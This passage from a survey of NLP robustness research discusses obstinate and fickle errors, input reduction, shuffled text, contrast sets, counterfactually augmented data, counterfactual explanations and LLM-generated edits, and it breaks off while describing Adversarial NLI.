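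This is the reverse of the problem with TextFooler, whose search favoured supposed synonyms that changed the meaning. The problem also affects the comparison between training methods. SAFER makes a model less likely to change its answer in general, which is an improvement whenever the antonym does not change the correct label. Part of the rise from 57.5% to 63.3% may therefore be correct behaviour. Human labels for the altered texts would show how much, and having experts write label-changing edits by hand avoids the problem.

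### Negation and current language models

Negating a question is another way to avoid the labelling problem. If "Madrid" is a correct answer to "What is the capital of Spain?", it is a wrong answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", so nobody has to label the second question to recognise an obstinate error. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) used this principle to build 105,048 examples from six existing collections of factual questions, logic problems and questions about images. They counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one.

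The eight models repeated their answers in 37.4% to 71.1% of cases. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had the lowest rate, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer 39.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52.0%. When a model changed its answer, the new one was usually of the right type, such as another city.

The open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues examined the models' internal workings and traced this to how the models process "not". The negation weakens the parts of the network that retrieve the original answer, "Madrid", and strengthens a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". If the support for "Madrid" is strong enough, the model still gives that answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also found that open models contain components that process negation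 correctly. Attention in the later layers promotes simple shortcuts that override these components, and accuracy improved greatly when the researchers disabled that attention. The word "not" can therefore affect a model's processing even when the answer stays the same.

Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, and a person might take the "not" for a slip and answer "Madrid". It would help to know how people answer the same questions. This objection is weaker for instructions, where negation is common and a mistake can do harm. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the wording contained a simple negation.

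### Questions cut down to a word or two

An antonym or a negation usually changes a text's correct answer, but deleting enough words leaves the text without one. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) did this with a procedure called input reduction. Like TextFooler, it estimates how much each word contributes to the model's confidence, but it starts with the least important word. It deletes that word and repeats the process for as long as the model's answer stays the same, trying several orders of deletion to find the shortest possible result.

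In one passage, John Jacob Astor gives Tesla money for a lighting system, and Tesla spends it on experiments in Colorado Springs. A reading system correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" A program then reduced the question to the single word "did". The system gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

In another example, a passage says where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised for the Super Bowl, and the question asks about the Broncos. The program deleted "Broncos" first. The question stopped making sense at that point, because a reader could no longer tell which team it meant, but the system's confidence stayed the same.

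Feng and colleagues applied the procedure to questions from SQuAD, hypotheses from SNLI and questions about images from VQA. They then gave people the original or reduced versions of 200 items per task. They chose only items that the model had answered correctly, and the procedure keeps its answer fixed, so the model was also right on every reduced version. The table shows people's scores, which are F1 for SQuAD and percentages of correct answers for the other two tasks.

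| Task | Average words left | People, original | People, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.5 (all SNLI) | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neutral | 1.5 (all SNLI) | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 1.5 (all SNLI) | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| VQA | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the reduced texts do not contain enough information to support any label. The results for SQuAD and for entailment fit this conclusion well. But people chose "contradiction" for 60.6% of the reduced contradictions, when guessing among three labels would give 33%. Either they could infer something from the remaining words, or they tended to choose "contradiction" when unsure.

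Some reduced texts have a clear correct label. In one SNLI item, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street", which contradicts it. The program reduced the hypothesis to "dancing", and the model still answered "contradiction" with 0.71 confidence. Most readers would say that "dancing" follows from the premise, so the model's answer is wrong and this is an ordinary obstinate error.

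### Shuffled words

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) took examples that BERT, RoBERTa and a related model had classified correctly, and randomly reordered the words of one sentence in each. On five of the six two-label tasks, 75% to 90% of the answers stayed the same, and the models' average confidence fell by only about 2%.

On the sixth task, the models had to say whether a sentence was grammatical, and their accuracy fell to 50.7%, about the level of guessing. This is probably their best result despite the low score, because they called most of the shuffled sentences ungrammatical, which is correct. The score was low because the researchers used the original labels, and half the original sentences were grammatical. Whether shuffling removes the correct label therefore depends on the task. Shuffling makes "ungrammatical" the correct label on the grammar task, and a reader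 can probably still tell that "thrilling are the performances film" is praise.

Pham and colleagues also swapped two nouns, which changes the meaning but leaves a sentence that looks normal. For example, "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" became "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" The models kept their answers about as often as they did after shuffling, or more often. If a system that identifies duplicate questions still answers "duplicate" after such a swap, it has usually made an obstinate error.

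Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues argue in *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021) that natural language inference is "technically undefined" on shuffled text. One sentence follows from another if it must be true whenever the other is, and a jumble of words is neither true nor false. They made 100 shuffled versions of each sentence pair, with no word in its original position. For 98.7% of the MultiNLI pairs, RoBERTa gave at least one shuffled version the original pair's correct label, although its accuracy on the unshuffled pairs was 90.6%.

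The 98.7% is less striking than it looks, because a program that picked one of the three labels at random would score almost 100%. Its chance of missing the correct label 100 times in a row is (2/3)¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. A more useful figure is 70.7%, the average share of shuffled versions that RoBERTa labelled correctly for pairs it had originally got right. That is about twice the rate of guessing. RoBERTa was also highly confident, so it was not guessing.

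Two experts then labelled 200 shuffled pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly. One got 58.1% right and the other 37.8%. Because of how the pairs were selected, RoBERTa's score on them was 100%, which weakens Sinha and colleagues' claim that the experts did much worse than the model. The first expert's score suggests that shuffling leaves some information about the label. If a skilled reader can work out the label of many shuffled pairs, a model that does the same has not obviously failed.

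### What should a model answer?

Tramèr and colleagues allow for a "garbage" value as the correct answer to an input. If that is the correct answer to nonsense, every classifier without a garbage option has a 100% error rate on meaningless strings, so error rates can't distinguish one such classifier from another. A useful test needs a different standard for how a model should respond to nonsense.

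Sinha and colleagues consider two ways a model that is sensitive to word order might respond to shuffled sentences. It could treat them as meaningless and always answer "neutral", or it could fail to interpret them and give all three labels equal probability. The first option gives "neutral" a second meaning, since the label normally means that the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. The second leaves the answer to chance, but the model's low confidence shows that it is uncertain. Pham and colleagues would prefer the model to reject the input, and they accept chance-level answers only where rejection is impossible.

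Two of these teams trained models to be uncertain about nonsense by rewarding high entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. After Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa this way on shuffled text, the share of MultiNLI pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, with no loss of accuracy on normal text. The new figure is close to a third, which suggests that the model now gives nearly all shuffled pairs the same label, so its labels alone would not show the uncertainty it was trained to have.

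Feng and colleagues trained models on reduced texts, again without harming accuracy on normal ones. The program could then reduce SQuAD questions only to an average of 5.0 words, compared with 2.3 before. It reduced the question about Astor's money to "spend Astor money on ?", which a reader can understand, and the model's confidence was 0.52 instead of 0.91.

*Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) adds an "invalid" label. A version of BERT trained with this label learned to flag shuffled sentence pairs, including pairs from a dataset it had not trained on. If a model with this option gives an invalid input any other label, that is an error in the ordinary sense, because the model could have given the correct answer.

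Chat models can reply that a question makes no sense, without special training to do so. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) replaced words in questions with antonyms or random words, keeping the sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. In their main example, a model answered "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" They argue that models can learn to associate a sentence pattern with a subject, such as geography, and answer from the pattern.

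Their experiments support this more strongly for antonyms than for nonsense. They trained three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on sentences in which each subject had its own pattern. When tested on the same subject, the models gave the expected answer 92% to 94% of the time with the original wording, 90% to 93% with antonyms, but only 13% to 24% with random words. Results varied widely for models without this training. On one sentiment task, Llama 4 Maverick gave the expected answer to 83% of the nonsense prompts but only 33% of the prompts with synonyms. This ordering is so strange that the test may be noisy.

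Even a confident answer to nonsense can be reasonable if the input still contains the information the task requires. Niu and Bansal tested two programs that exchange messages to find the one entry their databases share. When random words replaced everything except the names in the messages, the programs completed 95% of the tasks, compared with 94% normally, because the names were enough. By contrast, the word "did" contains no information about Tesla's money, so it cannot justify a system's 91% confidence in its answer.

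### Which of these errors are adversarial examples?

Some researchers reserve the term "adversarial example" for changes that preserve the label. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* that adversarial examples typically preserve both meaning and label, so a robust model should give the same answer before and after the change. Under this rule, an antonym swap that reverses a review's sentiment is not an adversarial example, whatever the model answers. The survey classifies rewrites that change the label as "debiased" data, or tests that break misleading patterns in a dataset. It also includes Jia and Liang's added sentences in this category, although they preserve the correct answer.

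The narrow definition is practical because researchers can copy the label from the original input, and a success rate measures only one kind of failure. But it also makes a model that never changes its answer look perfect. The broad definition counts any input that someone makes to cause a wrong answer, so it includes obstinate errors. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) accept that "adversarial example" has become an umbrella term for several failures, and ask researchers to define each one precisely. Reporting fickle and obstinate errors separately, as Chen and colleagues do, keeps the advantages of the narrow definition without hiding obstinate errors.

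Researchers are more divided over whether nonsense inputs count as adversarial. Goodfellow and colleagues called inputs "rubbish examples" if a model classifies them confidently but a person would assign them to no class. Feng and colleagues apply the name to their reduced questions and also call them adversarial, because each differs only slightly from a valid question. That is true when only "Broncos" has been deleted, but less convincing when only "did" remains. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that image models similarly stayed confident with 95% of the image masked. They distinguish these masked images from adversarial examples because the remaining pixels are unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues also exclude nonsense from their definition of obstinate examples by requiring the altered input to have a proper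 label.

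## Contrast sets and counterfactual rewrites: small edits made by people to change the label

People who edit a text by hand can make sure that the correct label changes, which an automatic antonym swap cannot guarantee. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to write such edits, mainly to train models. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts write them to test models.

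### Gaps in ordinary test sets

Researchers usually collect all the items of a dataset in the same way and set some aside at random for testing, so any accidental pattern in the training items also appears in the test items. In the inference dataset SNLI, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" often occur in contradictions but almost never in entailments. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever the word "cat" appears, without comparing the two sentences, will therefore rarely be marked wrong on the test. Gardner and colleagues use the term "systematic gaps" for missing cases such as entailments that contain "cat".

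Since nobody can fill all the gaps in a test set, one proposal is to fill in the area around some of its items. The people who built the dataset make small changes to an item that typically alter its correct label, and the resulting items form a contrast set. Formally, a contrast set is any sample of inputs x' within distance ε of the original item x, so that d(x, x') < ε, together with their correct labels. In practice, nobody computes d, and the builders judge which edits are small.

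The people making the edits begin by listing the abilities that the dataset is meant to test. One dataset asks which of two events happened first, and includes the sentence "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the events. An edit to a film review replaces "extremely tolerant" with "extremely amused" and "quite sick by the end" with "quite happy".

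Most edits took one to three minutes each, so a thousand would take 17 to 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues prefer that the people who built the dataset make the edits, rather than crowd workers, because they know best what it should test. They also doubt that a program could make the edits, since it would usually need to be able to perform the task already to change the correct label reliably.

### Contrast consistency

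In NLVR2, one of the datasets, a model has to decide whether a sentence about two photographs is true. The table gives an original item and three edits from Gardner and colleagues, with the answers of an imaginary model that ignores colour words.

| Sentence | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two similarly-colored and similarly-posed chow dogs are face to face in one image | True | True |
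| The same, with "cats" for "chow dogs" | False | False |
| The same, with "Three" for "Two" | False | False |
| The same, with "differently-colored but" for "similarly-colored and" | False | True |

The model gets three of the four items right, so its accuracy is 75%. Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. If the model makes one mistake in every set, its accuracy stays at 75% but its consistency is 0%.

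Consistency cannot be higher than accuracy on the items in the sets, and it falls as the sets get larger, so a low figure is not alarming in itself. The model tested on NLVR2 got 76.4% of the original items and 61.1% of the edited ones right, with about two edits per set. If its errors were independent, it would be consistent on 0.764 × 0.611², or 29%, of the sets, and it was actually consistent on 30.1%.

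### Results on ten datasets

For each of ten datasets, Gardner and colleagues tested a model that was among the best at the time. The scores are percentages, but the scoring methods differ between datasets, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Sentences about two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
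| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Order of events | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Grammatical structure | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Arguments for or against a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension with numbers | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Reading comprehension with pronouns | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
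| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Every score fell, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. The grammar items show a weakness that an ordinary test would probably miss. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the words after "talks" identify who the talks are with, whereas in "They demanded talks with great urgency", they describe the demanding. The program got both versions right in 17.3% of the pairs, although it scores 95.7% on a standard test of grammatical analysis. Its answer seems to depend on a few words such as "demanded talks with", regardless of what comes next.

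The edited items might be harder than the originals. To check, the researchers answered at least 100 original items and their edited versions from each of four datasets, and nobody answered items they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb film reviews, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref, while the models' scores fell by 9.6, 4.6, 15.2 and 15.1 points. Difficulty explains almost none of the model's drop on IMDb, but on Quoref people lost nearly half as many points as the model. There are no human scores for DROP and MC-TACO, where the models' scores fell furthest, and the people tested were specialists.

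A contrast set can show that a model fails near a test item, but not that it succeeds there, because experts write only a few of the many possible edits to that item.

### Rewriting reviews and sentence pairs

Kaushik and colleagues gave crowd workers a film review and asked them to rewrite it so that the opposite label applied. The new review had to be coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Others added sarcastic quotation marks, or changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". The researchers read every rewrite, rejected about 2%, and kept one for each of 2,440 reviews.

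They did the same with 2,500 pairs from SNLI. Workers rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels, and separately rewrote the premise to do so, producing four new pairs for each original. With the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", the hypothesis "Students are indoors" became "Students are on the soccer field". Three other workers checked the label of each new pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

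Counterfactually augmented data combines original texts with their rewrites to break misleading patterns. Suppose "horror" occurs in 70 negative reviews and 30 positive ones, so a model learns to treat the word as a sign of a negative review. If workers rewrite all 100 reviews to reverse their verdicts but keep the word "horror", it will occur in 100 negative reviews and 100 positive ones in the combined data, and will no longer be evidence of either verdict.

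The next table shows the accuracy of three models on original and rewritten reviews. The SVM is a simple model that weighs individual words.

| Training reviews | SVM: originals | SVM: rewrites | LSTM: originals | LSTM: rewrites | BERT: originals | BERT: rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 rewrites | 58.3% | 91.2% | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
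| 3,400, half of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The SVM and the LSTM did badly when tested on the kind of review, original or rewritten, that was missing from their training data. BERT's scores dropped much less, perhaps because it had been pretrained on a large amount of other text. Training on both kinds worked well for all three models, and the SVM and BERT scored less than two points lower on originals than they did after training on an equally large set of originals alone. Some of the gain on rewrites may come from learning how crowd workers edit, though, since BERT correctly distinguished rewritten reviews from originals 77.3% of the time.

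BERT did worse on inference. After training on about 1,700 original pairs, it got 72.2% of original pairs right, 59.5% of those with a new hypothesis and only 39.7% of those with a new premise. Training on 500,000 original pairs raised the last figure only to 54.3%. When trained on pairs with new premises instead, BERT got 66.3% of such pairs right but 50.6% of the originals. When trained on pairs with new hypotheses, it still got 71.9% of the originals right.

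An LSTM that saw only the hypothesis got 69.0% of the original pairs right, because people tend to word their hypotheses differently for different labels. On pairs with a new premise it scored 15.4%, far below the 33% expected from guessing. Changing the premise does not change this model's input, so its answer stays the same. If that answer was right for the original pair, it is wrong for both rewrites, which have the other two labels; if it was wrong, it is right for exactly one of them. The model's accuracy on the rewrites should therefore be half its 31% error rate on the originals, or 15.5%, almost exactly the 15.4% that Kaushik and colleagues measured.

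### Does it help in new domains?

If the rewrites break misleading patterns, they should help on texts from other sources, where those patterns may not hold. Kaushik and colleagues trained models on 3,400 film reviews and tested them on product reviews, tweets and reviews of local businesses. Models trained on a mix of originals and rewrites did better than models trained on originals alone in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and source. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

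The results for inference were less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding rewrites to a small set of originals helped on new kinds of text, but so did adding a similar number of ordinary pairs. The rewrites sometimes made models less robust on especially difficult items. If a rewrite takes as long to produce as a new example, there is no obvious reason to collect rewrites for training. The paper still recommends them for testing.

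*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) compared training on rewrites with training on ordinary SNLI pairs, using training sets of different sizes, and tested the models on MultiNLI. The rewrites were better only below about 2,000 examples. The reason seems to be variety, since models trained on the same number of examples did better when those examples covered more kinds of edit. Ordinary pairs also add new subjects and wordings that rewrites of the same few texts do not.

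Positive results on inference depend partly on the baseline. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports that training on human-written counterfactual data raised BERT's average accuracy on MultiNLI from 54.3% to 63.5%, while an LSTM's fell from 35.5% to 34.7%. The baseline was trained only on the original pairs, so part of BERT's gain may come from having more data.

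It is also unclear why the data helps with sentiment. One explanation is that it directs a model to the words that express the verdict, which carry over between domains. If so, adding noise to those passages in the training reviews should lower accuracy in other domains. When *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) added such noise, an SVM's accuracy on Yelp fell from 79.9% to 75.9%, but BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews rose from 76.2% to 79.3%.

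If variety matters, the instruction to change as little as possible may limit how much the rewrites help. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a program to write looser versions of reviews with larger changes, and in some settings these helped more than human rewrites. In *CREST* (2023), machine-written reviews equal to 4% of the IMDb data improved results in every new domain, and by more than human-written ones. Accuracy began to fall when the share reached 85%, but recovered when the researchers used the whole set. In *CATfOOD* (2023), machine-written examples improved a question-answering model on five of six new datasets.

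Recent results are still mixed. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) trained models on rewrites that language models had written in several languages. On natural language inference, this training made the models less robust in English but more robust in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. On a second dataset, it generally helped in all languages.

### The relation to adversarial examples

Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets, because adversarial examples change the model's answer without changing the correct label.

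Contrast sets are also made differently from automated attacks. An attack program keeps whatever fools a particular model. The experts wrote their edits without looking at a model's answers, because they did not want the items to reflect the peculiarities of one model, though they would allow a few trial runs to decide which abilities are worth testing. Contrast sets differ in the same way from datasets whose writers try to fool a model.

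As a result, the scores measure different things. Li and colleagues note in their survey that researchers judge attacks by success rate and number of queries, but use ordinary accuracy for tests such as contrast sets. Suppose each text has 20 possible edits, and a model has an independent 5% chance of getting each one wrong. An expert who writes one edit per text in advance will find an error rate of 5%. An attacker who tries all 20 will succeed on 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of the texts. Both results are correct, but the first is the error rate on a single edit and the second is the share of texts where at least one edit fools the model. Contrast consistency lies between them, because a model fails a whole set if it gets one item wrong, but nobody picked the items to be hard for that model.

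However, the IMDb results suggest that many errors on contrast sets are obstinate. BERT got 93.8% of the original reviews right, 84.2% of the edited reviews, and both versions in 77.8% of the pairs. So it was right about only the original in 16.0% of pairs and only the edited review in 6.4%. Together with the 77.8%, these add up to 100.2%, presumably because of rounding or small differences in the reviews counted, which leaves practically no pairs in which both answers were wrong. Because the two versions have opposite labels, a model that is right about exactly one of them has given both the same answer, so nearly all of BERT's errors on the edited reviews were obstinate.

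Some contrast sets can also reveal fickle errors. One edit of the sentence about Colonel Collins moves "once she was picked" to the front. The order of events stays the same, so the correct answer does too.

An edited item that the model gets wrong is not an adversarial example if the definition requires the label to stay the same. Under the broad definition, which covers any input intended to cause an error, the answer depends on how the item is used. The experts who wrote the items were testing whether the model would fail, not trying to make it fail, so the items do not qualify in that use. They do qualify if someone later picks out the ones that failed and uses them against the model. Those items would also arouse little suspicion, because the editors kept them coherent.

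### Counterfactual explanations

The word "counterfactual" has another use in machine learning. Suppose a bank's program refuses someone a loan. A counterfactual explanation names the smallest change to the application that would have altered the decision, for example a salary 5,000 euros higher and one outstanding loan fewer. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that researchers can find such explanations by solving the same problem that attackers solve. They look for the x' that minimises

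d(x, x') + λ d'(f(x'), y),

where y is the answer they want, d' measures how far the model's answer is from it, and λ sets how much this counts against staying close to x.

Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift also consider the two mathematically equivalent, and think the difference is that a person can understand a change in salary but not a change in scattered pixels. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which popular methods for producing the two are equivalent, and limits on how much their results can differ otherwise.

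Freiesleben disagrees that the two are the same thing, and asks the reader to imagine a classifier that is always right. It has counterfactuals, because one can alter a picture of a 3 until it shows a 9 and the classifier says so. But it has no adversarial examples, because it makes no mistakes. An adversarial example must therefore meet a condition that a counterfactual need not meet, namely that the new answer is wrong. In the notation used so far, the definitions are:

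- Counterfactual: the x' closest to x for which f(x') ≠ f(x)
- Adversarial example: any x' for which d(x, x') < ε, f(x') ≠ f(x) and f(x') ≠ O(x')

The definitions also differ in how close x' must be. An attacker can use any x' that is close enough, but an explanation has to use the closest one, because a more distant one may include irrelevant changes. If the explanation also changed the applicant's gender, the applicant might wrongly conclude that gender had affected the decision. Freiesleben considers this difference less important than the one about error.

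If a classifier switches its label for a film review from "positive" to "negative" when "brilliant" becomes "dreadful", the edit helps to explain its decision, and the new label is correct. If it also switches when "brilliant" becomes "superb", that edit helps to explain its decisions too, but it is also an adversarial example because the new label is wrong.

With loans, it is harder to tell whether the program has made a mistake. In another of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets the loan by claiming to have two more pets. This looks like a mistake, but we can't be certain unless we know whether an applicant with two more pets should get the loan. Freiesleben therefore applies the term "adversarial" only to inputs that have a true label.

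This definition requires the model's answer to change, so it excludes obstinate errors, which include most failures on contrast sets. The table compares what each kind of edit requires.

| Kind of edit | Model's answer | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example that preserves the label | Must change | Must stay the same |
| Counterfactual explanation | Must change | May change or stay the same |
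| Item in a contrast set | May change or stay the same | Usually changes |
| Counterfactual rewrite for training | Plays no part | Must change |

Because of these differences, "valid" has two meanings here as well. *iFlip* (2026), which concerns explanations, measures validity as the share of texts for which the model's answer changes. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) concerns training data, where the correct label has to change. A successful synonym attack changes the model's answer but not the correct label, so it is valid only in the first sense.

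Language models can also write explanations of their own decisions, but they are not good at finding the smallest change that would alter a decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested them on tables of data, asking, for example, what blood pressure would have led the model to predict a low risk. The best models nearly always named a value that changed their prediction, but it was much further from the original than necessary. When asked for the smallest change, the models mostly suggested values that did not change the prediction.

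### Edits written by language models

Language models can now also write edits that change the correct label. In *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, Lin (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to produce 3,000 edited SNLI pairs in 90 minutes. ELECTRA-small, a small language model, scored 89.0% on the ordinary test and 83.2% on the edited pairs. Lin checked a tenth of the pairs by hand, found them reliable and did no further checks. But the score fell by only 5.8 points, so if even a few percent of the labels were wrong, that would account for much of the drop.

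After training with the edited pairs, the model scored 90.6% on them, but this is weak evidence because it had already seen those pairs. Its score on a second set written by Gemini rose from 85.0% to 87.9%, which is better evidence, although the model may have learned something about how Gemini writes.

When people check edits made by language models, the results vary widely with the task. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), language models introduced flaws into research papers, and annotators judged 88% of the edits to the papers' reasoning correct and 91.3% plausible. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models had to change medical cases just enough to alter the answer, and 228 of 900 attempts were valid. In 385 of the failures, the new details did not change the correct answer. In 175, the model changed more than it needed to, and in 104 it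 stated the new answer instead of changing the medical facts.

Researchers often use a second model, instead of people, to judge whether a rewrite has changed the label. Wang and colleagues compared 15 such judges with 90 native English speakers. Five models rewrote news items, film reviews and SNLI pairs, and at least two people chose a label for each text in a sample. Judges that came from a different model family than the rewriting model, and had no special training on the dataset, came closest to the human results. Even for the best judge, the share of labels marked as changed differed from the human share by an average of 22.78 percentage points.

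On SNLI, the judge models missed many label changes, while people found that every sampled rewrite had changed the label. On film reviews, people found a changed label in only 42% to 73% of the texts, depending on the model and method, and most judge models reported considerably more. (This reading reverses the order in which the paper says it subtracted the two rates, because that order would put the SNLI rates above 100%.) Models that were especially accurate on the original datasets were often poor judges, perhaps because they had learned patterns that the rewrites break.

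One also cannot simply rely on a model to check its own work. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested ten models on judging material they had produced, and their consistency with their own output varied with the model and the kind of test. In one case, Gemini 2.5 listed attributes of an example and then classified the example as lacking at least one of them.

Stricter checks remove more bad edits but also many good ones. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two language models judged 529 human-edited reviews whose correct labels were known from crowd workers. The rule for accepting an edit excluded 84% of those that had failed to change the label. Of the edits it accepted, 94% had changed the label, compared with 83% of all 529. But the rule also excluded half of the successful edits, partly for faults that the crowd workers' labels did not cover, such as awkward wording. In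 *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet judges each edit, Claude Opus corrects it once if it fails, and the researchers discard it if it fails again.

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found that good items are not lost at random, so losing them can do harm. They used minimal pairs, each made up of two sentences that differ in one point of grammar, with only one meant to be acceptable. A tested model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Many people had judged each pair, so the researchers knew which labels readers supported.

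When three language models chose the better sentence in each of 348 English pairs, they agreed with the majority of readers 93.7% to 95.3% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. Most of the labels were already right, though, and of the 19 pairs whose label readers did not support, the models caught only 9% to 20%, while a single human judge caught 47%. The models caught more when they rated each sentence separately, but they also rejected many good pairs.

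The good pairs that the filters rejected were harder for other language models. Across English and Quebec French, ten open models scored 18.9 points lower on the good pairs that the main filter rejected than on those it accepted. Filtering therefore raised the models' scores by 5.6 points more than removing the same number of pairs at random. Tang and Qu repeated the test in Dutch, with every step fixed in advance, and found a gap of 13.4 points. The order of the models hardly changed, so a filtered benchmark can still show which model is better. But it overstates how well they all perform, because filtering removes some of the items that people get right and models get wrong.

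## Inputs that were never altered: natural and human-written adversarial examples

Contrast sets and most attacks alter an existing text, but the broad definition of an adversarial example also covers unaltered inputs that fool a model, such as Goodfellow's photograph of an apple in a mesh bag. For these inputs, the tester has no original to measure distance from or copy a label from, and can only check whether the model's answer, f(x), differs from the correct one, O(x).

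Adversarial inputs that were never altered are often called "natural adversarial examples". The term can refer to real inputs that people select because a model fails on them, inputs that a program generates to resemble real data, or new inputs that people write to fool a model.

### Selected photographs and generated sentences

The term "natural adversarial examples" became known through research on images. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) collected photographs from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. The researchers deleted every photograph that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, labelled correctly, and any for which it gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained. The researchers then limited how often the same mistake could recur, which left 1,452, and chose 80 clear ones by hand.

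The finished collection, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 classes. DenseNet-121, a classifier that was not used in the filtering, labelled only about 2% of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually label at least 90% of standard photographs from the same classes correctly. The researchers estimate that people score about 90% on ImageNet-A.

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, used the word for altered inputs that could plausibly have come from the same source as the real ones. They trained a generator G, which turns a list of numbers z into a sentence, and an inverter I, which finds the list for a given sentence. For a sentence x, their program looks for the nearest list that changes the classifier's answer:

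x' = G(z'), where z' minimises ‖z' − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z')) ≠ f(x).

Unlike a shifted word embedding, a shifted list always gives a usable result, because the generator turns any list into a sentence.

In one example, the premise is "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling" and the hypothesis is "The man is walking his dog", a contradiction. The program fooled a simple classifier with "The man is walking by the dog", which the classifier labelled as entailment. To change the label given by the most accurate of three classifiers, the program needed a sentence further from the original hypothesis, "A man is winning a race". That classifier labelled it neutral, which is defensible if "a man" need not be the man who is grilling.

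Zhao and colleagues' examples still have an original sentence, so, like synonym swaps, they are valid only if the label stays the same. The researchers acknowledge that they assume this for small changes. In a pilot study of 20 sentence pairs, they asked people about grammar and similarity, but not about the label. Of the sentences that fooled the most accurate classifier, people judged 78% grammatical and 58% similar to the original.

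### Adversarial NLI: people against a model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had people write new items for natural language inference while a model tried to label them. Each item went through four steps:

1. The writer receives a passage and a target label, such as "entailment", and writes a hypothesis to fit.
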